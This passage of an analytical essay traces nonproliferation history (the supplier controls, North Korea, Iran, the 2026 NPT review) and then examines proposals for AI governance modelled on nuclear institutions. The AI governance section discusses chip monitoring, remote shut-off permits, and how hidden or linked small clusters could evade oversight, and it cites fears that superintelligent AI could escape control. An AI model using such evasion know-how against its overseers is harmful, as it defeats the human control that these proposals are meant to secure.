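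Officials call such goods dual-use. One example was the inverter, a device that controls the electric current to a motor. Factories use inverters in many kinds of machinery, but a centrifuge needs one that runs at an unusually high frequency. British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for enrichment, but they decided to put inverters under export control only in the autumn of 1978, after meeting a manufacturer, Emerson. An official at the Department of Trade accepted the decision reluctantly, as he doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on other trade.

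Britain then had to persuade other governments one by one. It started with the five countries whose companies it thought made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It next approached six more that might be able to make them. According to Stewart, Pakistan already had working centrifuges in 1978. American diplomats had concentrated on stopping the French reprocessing plant. They succeeded, but by then Pakistan was putting its main effort into enrichment.

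Regular meetings might have produced common controls sooner, but probably not soon enough to stop Pakistan, because the group had barely discussed dual-use goods before its meetings stopped. Khan's suppliers later helped him sell the technology, and his network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 2003, American and British officials intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya from a factory in Malaysia.

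The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the suppliers to meet again in March 1991. Within about a year they agreed on a list of dual-use goods. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. France no longer objected, since it had decided to join the NPT.

### The exemption for India

The requirement for full-scope safeguards ruled out most nuclear trade with India, which kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule. The United States, which wanted a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, had lobbied hard for the exemption, and several smaller members dropped their objections only at the end. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to IAEA inspectors and continue its moratorium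 on nuclear testing.

Supporters could point out that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. In 1956, India had made this argument about states with military programmes. The exemption also gave a country outside the NPT much of the civil trade that others had joined the treaty to get. The National Security Archive writes that the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime". France had used the consensus rule to block a stricter policy for 17 years, but the rule did not prevent a more powerful member from later securing an exception to that policy.

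### Is it a cartel?

Importing countries objected to the group as soon as they learned of it. Iran, Brazil, Yugoslavia and others said that it violated Article IV of the NPT, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, though Brazil had not signed the treaty. In 1977 the Shah invited officials and nuclear industry representatives to a conference in Iran, where they criticised Carter's policy. Even analysts in Bonn compared the suppliers to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

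The suppliers answer that buyers can still get nuclear technology if they accept inspection, and that exporters would be less willing to sell it without some assurance about its use. They published the guidelines in 1978 largely to dispel talk of a "secret cartel". The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, says that any NPT party can join if it can supply listed goods and is willing to apply the rules.

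The members did not fix prices or divide up customers, and they competed fiercely for sales. But the importers were partly right about enrichment and reprocessing, where "restraint" could mean refusing a buyer that had accepted every inspection. Restraint also benefited companies that already sold enriched uranium. In July 1974 Kissinger's advisers expected France to cooperate partly because new enrichment plants abroad would undermine its investment in its own plants. The importers also had no say in the rules. In November 1975 the group discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

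## North Korea, Iran and whether the treaty slowed the spread

North Korea and Iran both joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and both hid nuclear work from the IAEA. The agency's Board reported both to the UN Security Council, so the two cases test enforcement as well as inspection.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the Soviet Union had reportedly made joining a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.) The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

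North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, listed several plants that the IAEA had not officially known about. They included a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. The first of the larger reactors was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

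North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said they had separated it in a single operation in 1990 and had no more. The IAEA tested this claim by analysing samples of the plutonium and the separation waste. Their compositions would have matched if both had come from the same fuel, but they did not. The analysis also pointed to several operations. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it declared, though inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

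Measuring the waste in two other buildings might have answered that question. North Korea had left these buildings out of its declaration, and American satellite pictures showed that it had camouflaged them with trees. It called them military installations and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection, the first time the agency had tried to use this power at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

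The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" the country to honour its safeguards agreement.

### The deal of 1994

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect, but continued to obstruct inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded the small reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, which might have shown whether North Korea had removed earlier fuel for reprocessing. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to negotiate.

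In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. The United States would organise the construction of two modern power reactors, costing about $4 billion, and supply heavy oil in the meantime. North Korea did not have to open the two waste stores until much of the reactor project was finished, at least five years later.

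American critics objected that the Agreed Framework rewarded North Korea for stopping something it had already promised not to do. Fischer thought nobody had a credible alternative. In his reading, Washington decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production, even under inspection. The deal was therefore stricter than the NPT, which allows reprocessing under safeguards, but it left the existing violation unresolved for years.

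The freeze held at Yongbyon until the end of 2002. If the first of the larger reactors had started on time and run as planned, it could have made around 300 kilograms of plutonium in those years. But the IAEA made no progress on the missing plutonium. Its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks without agreement on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that checking the original declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme for doing so.

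In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied saying so. The international consortium building the reactors suspended the oil deliveries, and North Korea ended the freeze. On 22 December its technicians began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December the government ordered the inspectors to leave.

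### Withdrawal and the Security Council

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, which was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with any threat to peace, according to *NPT Withdrawal*. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Du Preez and Potter (2003) report in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that most other governments thought a new notice period had begun and would end on 10 April.

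The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again in February. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the longer notice would expire. Its president told reporters that members were concerned, but VOA's *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003) reports that they did not agree on any statement. RFE/RL (2003) reported that China and Russia opposed a condemnation because they feared it would escalate the crisis.

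The veto only partly explains this weak response. Du Preez and Potter write that the United States had helped put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action. The American ambassador said he was satisfied with the meeting. North Korea had again threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and the Council was bitterly divided over the American invasion of Iraq.

North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until that year. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal but had to leave in 2009. By November 2021 North Korea had carried out six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

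IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months by analyzing less than 100 grams of plutonium and some waste. But the agency could not make a government open a building, and the states that could apply pressure were unwilling to risk a war.

### Iran's undeclared plants and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared sites, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare Natanz because it had not accepted the IAEA's 1992 change to the rules on new plants. Under the earlier rules, it had to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors soon found that Iran had also failed to report imported uranium and experiments with it, which the 180-day rule did not excuse.

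The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, during that time. That amount contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran also accepted wider inspections, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

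President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped the wider inspections in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapon grade, that April. The UN sanctions returned in 2025 after talks on restoring the agreement failed.

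### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the IAEA had also spent years investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran, which Western officials thought might come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran said its nuclear programme had always been peaceful. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

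Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and the IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's enriched uranium stock since the attacks. That stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60 percent, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits the IAEA's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it.

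The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides would negotiate over enrichment within 60 days, and the United States would end its sanctions. Fighting resumed about two weeks after the signing.

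On 9 September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the move, and either can veto any new sanctions.

Inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has also noted regular traffic at the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that Iran may be moving some of this uranium to the area of the new plant.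 On 12 November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a point, since inspectors were about to visit Isfahan when the bombing started. But Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle to inspection. Iran disputes this and says the strikes have made safe access impossible. Its president has also said inspections could resume as part of a diplomatic agreement, so Iran seems to be withholding access partly as a bargaining chip.

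The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also meant the IAEA no longer knew where the most dangerous material was. Other governments may conclude from the two cases that building a bomb is safer than staying in the treaty. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran was still a member when the United States and Israel bombed its inspected plants. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian politicians are discussing withdrawal.

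### The Review Conference of 2026

The NPT's parties met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, but failed to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear plants.

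The two previous conferences had also failed. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a goal the parties had endorsed in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to a single regional dispute and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. Viet, however, said that the sentence on Iran was a very important reason but that other parts of the text had caused difficulties too.

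Viet described a third failure to agree on a final document as "disastrous" for the regime. The legal effect is small, because the treaty and its safeguards continue without one. But states without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 partly in return for stronger reviews, and no review has produced an agreed document in more than 15 years.

### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear states

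When Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, four had it. Nine have it now.

| State | When it got the bomb | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 1945–1952 | Joined as nuclear-weapon states |
| France, China | 1960 and 1964 | Joined as nuclear-weapon states in 1992 |
| Israel | Probably by 1967, never officially confirmed | Never joined |
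| India | First test in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Around 1980, later dismantled | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and went on to build a bomb. This is an impressive record for a treaty with some 190 parties, but the comparison with Kennedy's figure is weaker evidence that the treaty worked than it seems. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, not making a careful forecast. Nuclear weapons were also spreading much more slowly than he feared before the treaty could have had much effect. Only six states had the bomb when the treaty entered into force, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had not yet ratified it.

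### The selection problem

A simple comparison of members with non-members does not show whether the treaty slowed the spread either, because governments that did not want the bomb had the least to lose by joining. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join. Of the other 20, ten join and ten stay out, and five from each group later try to build a bomb. That is about 6 percent of the 90 members and 50 percent of the ten non-members. The treaty appears to have cut the risk ninefold, even though it changed no government's behaviour in this example.

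The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their data record which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons each year. They estimated how inclined each government was to join the NPT from its record of joining other treaties, and compared members with similarly inclined non-members. Even after this adjustment, states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue the bomb.

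This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but a government's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it wants nuclear weapons, since it might readily sign treaties on trade or human rights and still want a bomb. Few states have ever tried to build one, and researchers disagree about when some of those attempts began. Another political scientist, Mark Bell, raised a wider doubt the same year in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*. He tested the factors that statistical studies commonly use to explain the spread of nuclear weapons and found that most predicted it poorly.

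The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty reassured a non-member that its neighbours were not building bombs, that state would have less reason to build one, and the gap between members and non-members would shrink.

### Alliances, pressure and lack of demand

Many states that could have built a bomb had American protection. In 2003, after North Korea withdrew from the treaty, du Preez and Potter expected South Korea and Japan to remain without nuclear weapons because both benefited from the American nuclear deterrent. They were less sure what would happen if North Korea tested a bomb. North Korea has since tested six, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built one.

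American pressure also stopped some programmes directly. Du Preez and Potter credit it with ending early weapons efforts in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which had ratified the NPT, so membership alone had not stopped them. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has deterred many more. The countries most dependent on the United States tend not to start a programme, so Washington imposes sanctions mostly on governments willing to bear them, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

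Other governments decided that they did not need a bomb, and some joined the treaty only afterwards, so their membership was largely a result of that decision. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining. Argentina and Brazil joined in 1995 and 1998, after their rivalry had eased and they had opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors.

These explanations do not rule out a role for the treaty. The United States could press South Korea harder because the NPT made a weapons programme a breach of a promise, and the treaty gave governments that had given up the bomb a way to convince their neighbours. It probably did slow the spread, mainly by helping undecided governments stay out and by making cheating easier to notice and punish. The evidence does not show how many more states would have built the bomb without it, and North Korea shows how little the treaty could do against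 a government determined to build one and ready to accept the consequences.

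## Proposals for AI institutions modelled on the nuclear ones

Researchers who write about AI governance have drawn on almost every stage of this history, from Szilard's secrecy to the NPT. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed their work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for writing in English, then followed up the reference lists. She kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI, drew explicitly on the nuclear case and made recommendations. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that only proposed extending existing law to particular uses, such as AI in weapons.

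The 43 works deal with four problems:

- how scientists and governments handle a powerful technology in its first years;
- how rival states compete over it and deter one another;
- what international agencies and treaties could do;
- how a government should regulate safety at home, for example through oversight and liability rules like those for nuclear power.

Hatz argues that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology don't require the two to be alike, in response to the common objection that AI is too different to share nuclear technology's institutions. Some authors borrow concepts, as when one group adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. Others use the history as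 a warning, or to show that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership.

This is a fair defence of studying the history, but if finding that a nuclear institution would not work for AI also counts as a useful result, the comparison can hardly fail. The works also can't show whether studying another technology would have been more useful, because Hatz chose them for drawing lessons from the nuclear case. Proposals that copy a particular nuclear mechanism do depend on some similarity between the two technologies.

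### An inspecting agency and a chip agreement

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested it, and UN secretary-general António Guterres supported it. Critics attacked it before anyone had worked out how the agency would operate. Belfield (2024) set out a detailed design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The design of these institutions depends on how companies build AI. Companies train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A regulator can estimate the FLOP before training begins but often learns what a model can do only afterwards.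 In 2023 the United States therefore required companies to report any training that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Belfield's International AI Agency would write safety standards for training on this scale, check that states and companies followed them, and share the benefits of AI. He takes this combination from the IAEA's Statute. The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments had already set up, and would send inspectors into data centres only later. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips, looking for signs of tampering with the monitoring devices.

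Access to chips would be the main reward for joining. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Article III of the NPT puts a similar condition on nuclear exports. Belfield expects the threat of a cutoff to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't compete for long with stockpiled ones. The agreement would build on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly against China.

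Companies would report each transfer of these chips to a register, which could begin with only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, a monitor could check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the response, since a chip moved to another continent would take too long to reply. A special processor could also slow the chip or shut it down unless it regularly received a new electronic permit. Hatz describes a similar plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and deny essential inputs to states that stayed out.

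Belfield answers three common objections. The first is that governments agreed about the dangers of the bomb but do not agree about those of AI. He replies that independent tests of AI models will supply evidence. The IAEA's founders also agreed less than this objection assumes, as their disputes over safeguards showed. The second is that software is intangible. Belfield answers that training it requires enormous physical plants, and that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he disputes.

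China is a harder problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. But he also argues that the chip agreement isn't hostile to China, because it would give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. These positions conflict, because if China can't join the agency, it can't regain access, and the agreement would only add more countries to enforce the existing ban. The agreement might still influence buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though Belfield expects them to resent it.

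### Limited spread or an international monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) bases its proposals on what great powers have accepted in the past. Its "NPT+" would limit the most advanced AI to a few states, which would agree on rules for using it. Other states would get economic benefits in return for not having their own, which might include using the models over the internet without holding a copy.

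The leading states would not have to admit inspectors, just as the NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to. They would also have less to fear from cheating, because the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. Tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring how a government uses them at home. The weak points are familiar from the nuclear case: companies want to sell, excluded states resent the rules, and great powers excuse friendly states, as the United States did when it won India an exemption from the suppliers' rules.

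NPT+ would work best if the danger from AI levelled off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, another warhead added little, so they could agree to limit their numbers. AI may never reach such a point. If each advance remains worth taking risks for, the few states in the club will keep taking them, and keeping other states out will not make the club safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this, but think NPT+ could be enough if developers learned to make some class of AI systems reliably follow their makers' intentions and had little to gain from going beyond it. Otherwise the world would need something stronger.

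One stronger option is to limit the leading states too and verify that they comply. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The great powers that renounced biological weapons had nuclear ones. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from space after the superpowers had largely given up on putting them there. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defences began to look workable. The 1963 test ban also fits this pattern, since both sides could go on testing underground.

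Their other option follows the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips, much as the Authority would have controlled uranium, so nobody could build the most powerful AI without it. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a government was using its data centre for permitted or forbidden training, because no government would have a large enough one. The cost of catching up might also deter rivals.

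Governments would worry about who controlled such a body. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that large training runs could require electronic keys from several states, so that either the United States or China could stop one by withholding its key. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. The consultants of 1946 relied instead on each power's ability to seize the plants on its own soil. Destroying a data centre would be less likely to start a race than seizing a plutonium plant, but somebody might copy the AI models first.

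Neither safeguard would persuade a government that expects to win. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and a state with a clear lead in AI would have a similar reason to refuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states accept limits more readily while they are unsure who will win. They conclude that it is too early to tell which of these arrangements is most feasible.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

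The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's study of Szilard, has the most restrictive plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to keep such systems under control, and that this could lead to human extinction. The halt would last until researchers had learned how to control them, possibly for decades.

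The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

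MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists precedents for most of the treaty's articles:

| Provision | Precedent |
|---|---|
| States may not build superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so | Article I of the NPT |
| States gather their chips into a few monitored sites | START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces |
| Monitors check how the chips are used | The IAEA's cameras and sensors, and START I's sharing of missile-test data |
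| States restrict research that would make AI much more capable or cheaper to train | The secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act |
| Members can ask for inspections at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

The veto would cause trouble on the proposed executive council, as it did at the UN in 1946. The council would begin with the United States and China as its only members and would decide unanimously. Since it must approve short-notice inspections, either government could apparently block one on its own territory. The draft compensates by having both governments keep watch with their own intelligence services. If members had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, they could also respond, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks. But an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse,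 could start a nuclear war, so the threat of attack is credible mainly against weaker states.

The proposed withdrawal rules are stricter than the NPT's. A state would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and during that time cooperate in giving up the means to build superintelligence. This would help only if the departing government complied, and North Korea did not comply even with the NPT's three-month notice requirement.

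Lack of political will is the largest obstacle. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that this could change once leaders understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. The history of arms control gives reason to doubt this. Great powers will sometimes admit inspectors, as they did under START I, but that treaty limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. The MIRI treaty would require the two leading states to give up a technology that each might expect to be decisive.

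MIRI expects governments to adopt the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree on binding limits only after testing verification methods together. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or public pressure might speed this up.

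### What the years 1944–1951 suggest about political will

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe name two conditions that make governments more likely to take radical proposals seriously: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. Both existed in 1945. They add that a coalition for international control will include people with different motives, and that support from those who care mainly about national power may be crucial. Secretary of State Byrnes, for example, took a hard line on the bomb at first but accepted a cooperative plan after he saw that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

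Zaidi and Dafoe's other lessons are less encouraging. Support for radical schemes can be brief or cynical. Officials often muddle through with poor information and short-term aims, and secrecy makes it harder for them to think carefully. A government may also fall behind its rivals if its attempt to cooperate fails. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that these lessons come from a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

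They also point out that governments may have to act on AI before its dangers are as obvious as Hiroshima made those of nuclear weapons. This is a problem for any plan that depends on a crisis. But even an obvious danger doesn't guarantee agreement, since the Baruch Plan had effectively failed within about 18 months of Hiroshima. The better argument for drafting a treaty now is that governments may have little time later. In 1946 the American consultants had to produce their plan in less than eight weeks.

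### Chips and fissile material

Even willing governments would need something they could control. In the nuclear regime this is fissile material, and all these designs rely to some degree on chips to serve the same purpose for AI.

| Question | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect it? | It emits radiation, and the plants that process it shed telltale particles | Chips do neither, though large data centres are hard to hide |
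| How many suppliers are there? | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list | 1 to 3 for many steps in production |
| Can people copy the product? | No | Yes, because a trained model is a file |
| Does the amount needed fall over time? | Very little | By about a factor of three a year |
| Is there an agreed dangerous amount? | Yes, the significant quantity | No |

Chips look easiest to control at the point of manufacture. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield concludes that this supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. His figures don't quite show that, because they count makers of dual-use goods, such as the inverters that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges, while only a handful of companies sell enriched uranium itself. Still, a state building its own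 enrichment plant has more suppliers to choose from than a state trying to make advanced chips.

Chips are harder to find than uranium once they leave the factory, and they release nothing like the particles that reveal an enrichment plant. A cluster at MIRI's limit is about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers to find hidden clusters. They insist on locating the chips that already exist, whereas Belfield relies mostly on withholding new ones. Old chips matter much more if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of AI ability than if it is to stop a country from keeping up with the leaders.

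In one respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they don't get used up and the same machine can do permitted or forbidden work without leaving the building. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues think this would probably require continuous physical access with present technology.

The ease of copying an AI model has no direct nuclear parallel. An enrichment plant must repeat its work for every kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and needs far fewer chips to use the model than to train it. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a government. Controls on chips can't recover a stolen model. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before it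 produces a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training.

Gains in efficiency create a further problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a model takes C operations to train now, an equally capable one will take this many after n years:

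C / 3ⁿ

At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² after a little more than four years, and would escape MIRI's monitoring altogether. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress. The draft treaty therefore restricts research, though Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea. Better centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, but a bomb still needs roughly as much uranium as it did when the IAEA set its significant quantities in the 1970s.

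A FLOP threshold is the closest AI equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, though FLOP measure work done, as separative work units do for enrichment. Experts could estimate that amount for the IAEA, but nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 American reporting threshold, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest models, while MIRI's would have to fall as training became more efficient.

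The draft treaty does give inspectors time as well as an amount, much as the IAEA's rules do. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, they would take this long to reach the ban:

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

A single small, undeclared cluster would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need years to complete a banned training run. That delay disappears if the restrictions on research fail, or if a violator can link many small clusters together.

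### Encryption, the internet and genetic engineering

The nuclear case is only one of four that Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines for RAND, an American research organisation. He compares the technologies on features that affect how well governments can control them:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering, in the 1970s |
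|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civil uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks nuclear institutions could be a useful model if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet. AI that is dangerous but easy to build would be difficult to govern.

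He cites encryption as a warning about that case. The American government tried to stop the spread of strong encryption with export controls, but the algorithms spread anyway, and the right to free speech made the controls legally doubtful. MIRI's restrictions on research could run into the same problems, though MIRI hopes they would be easier to enforce because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

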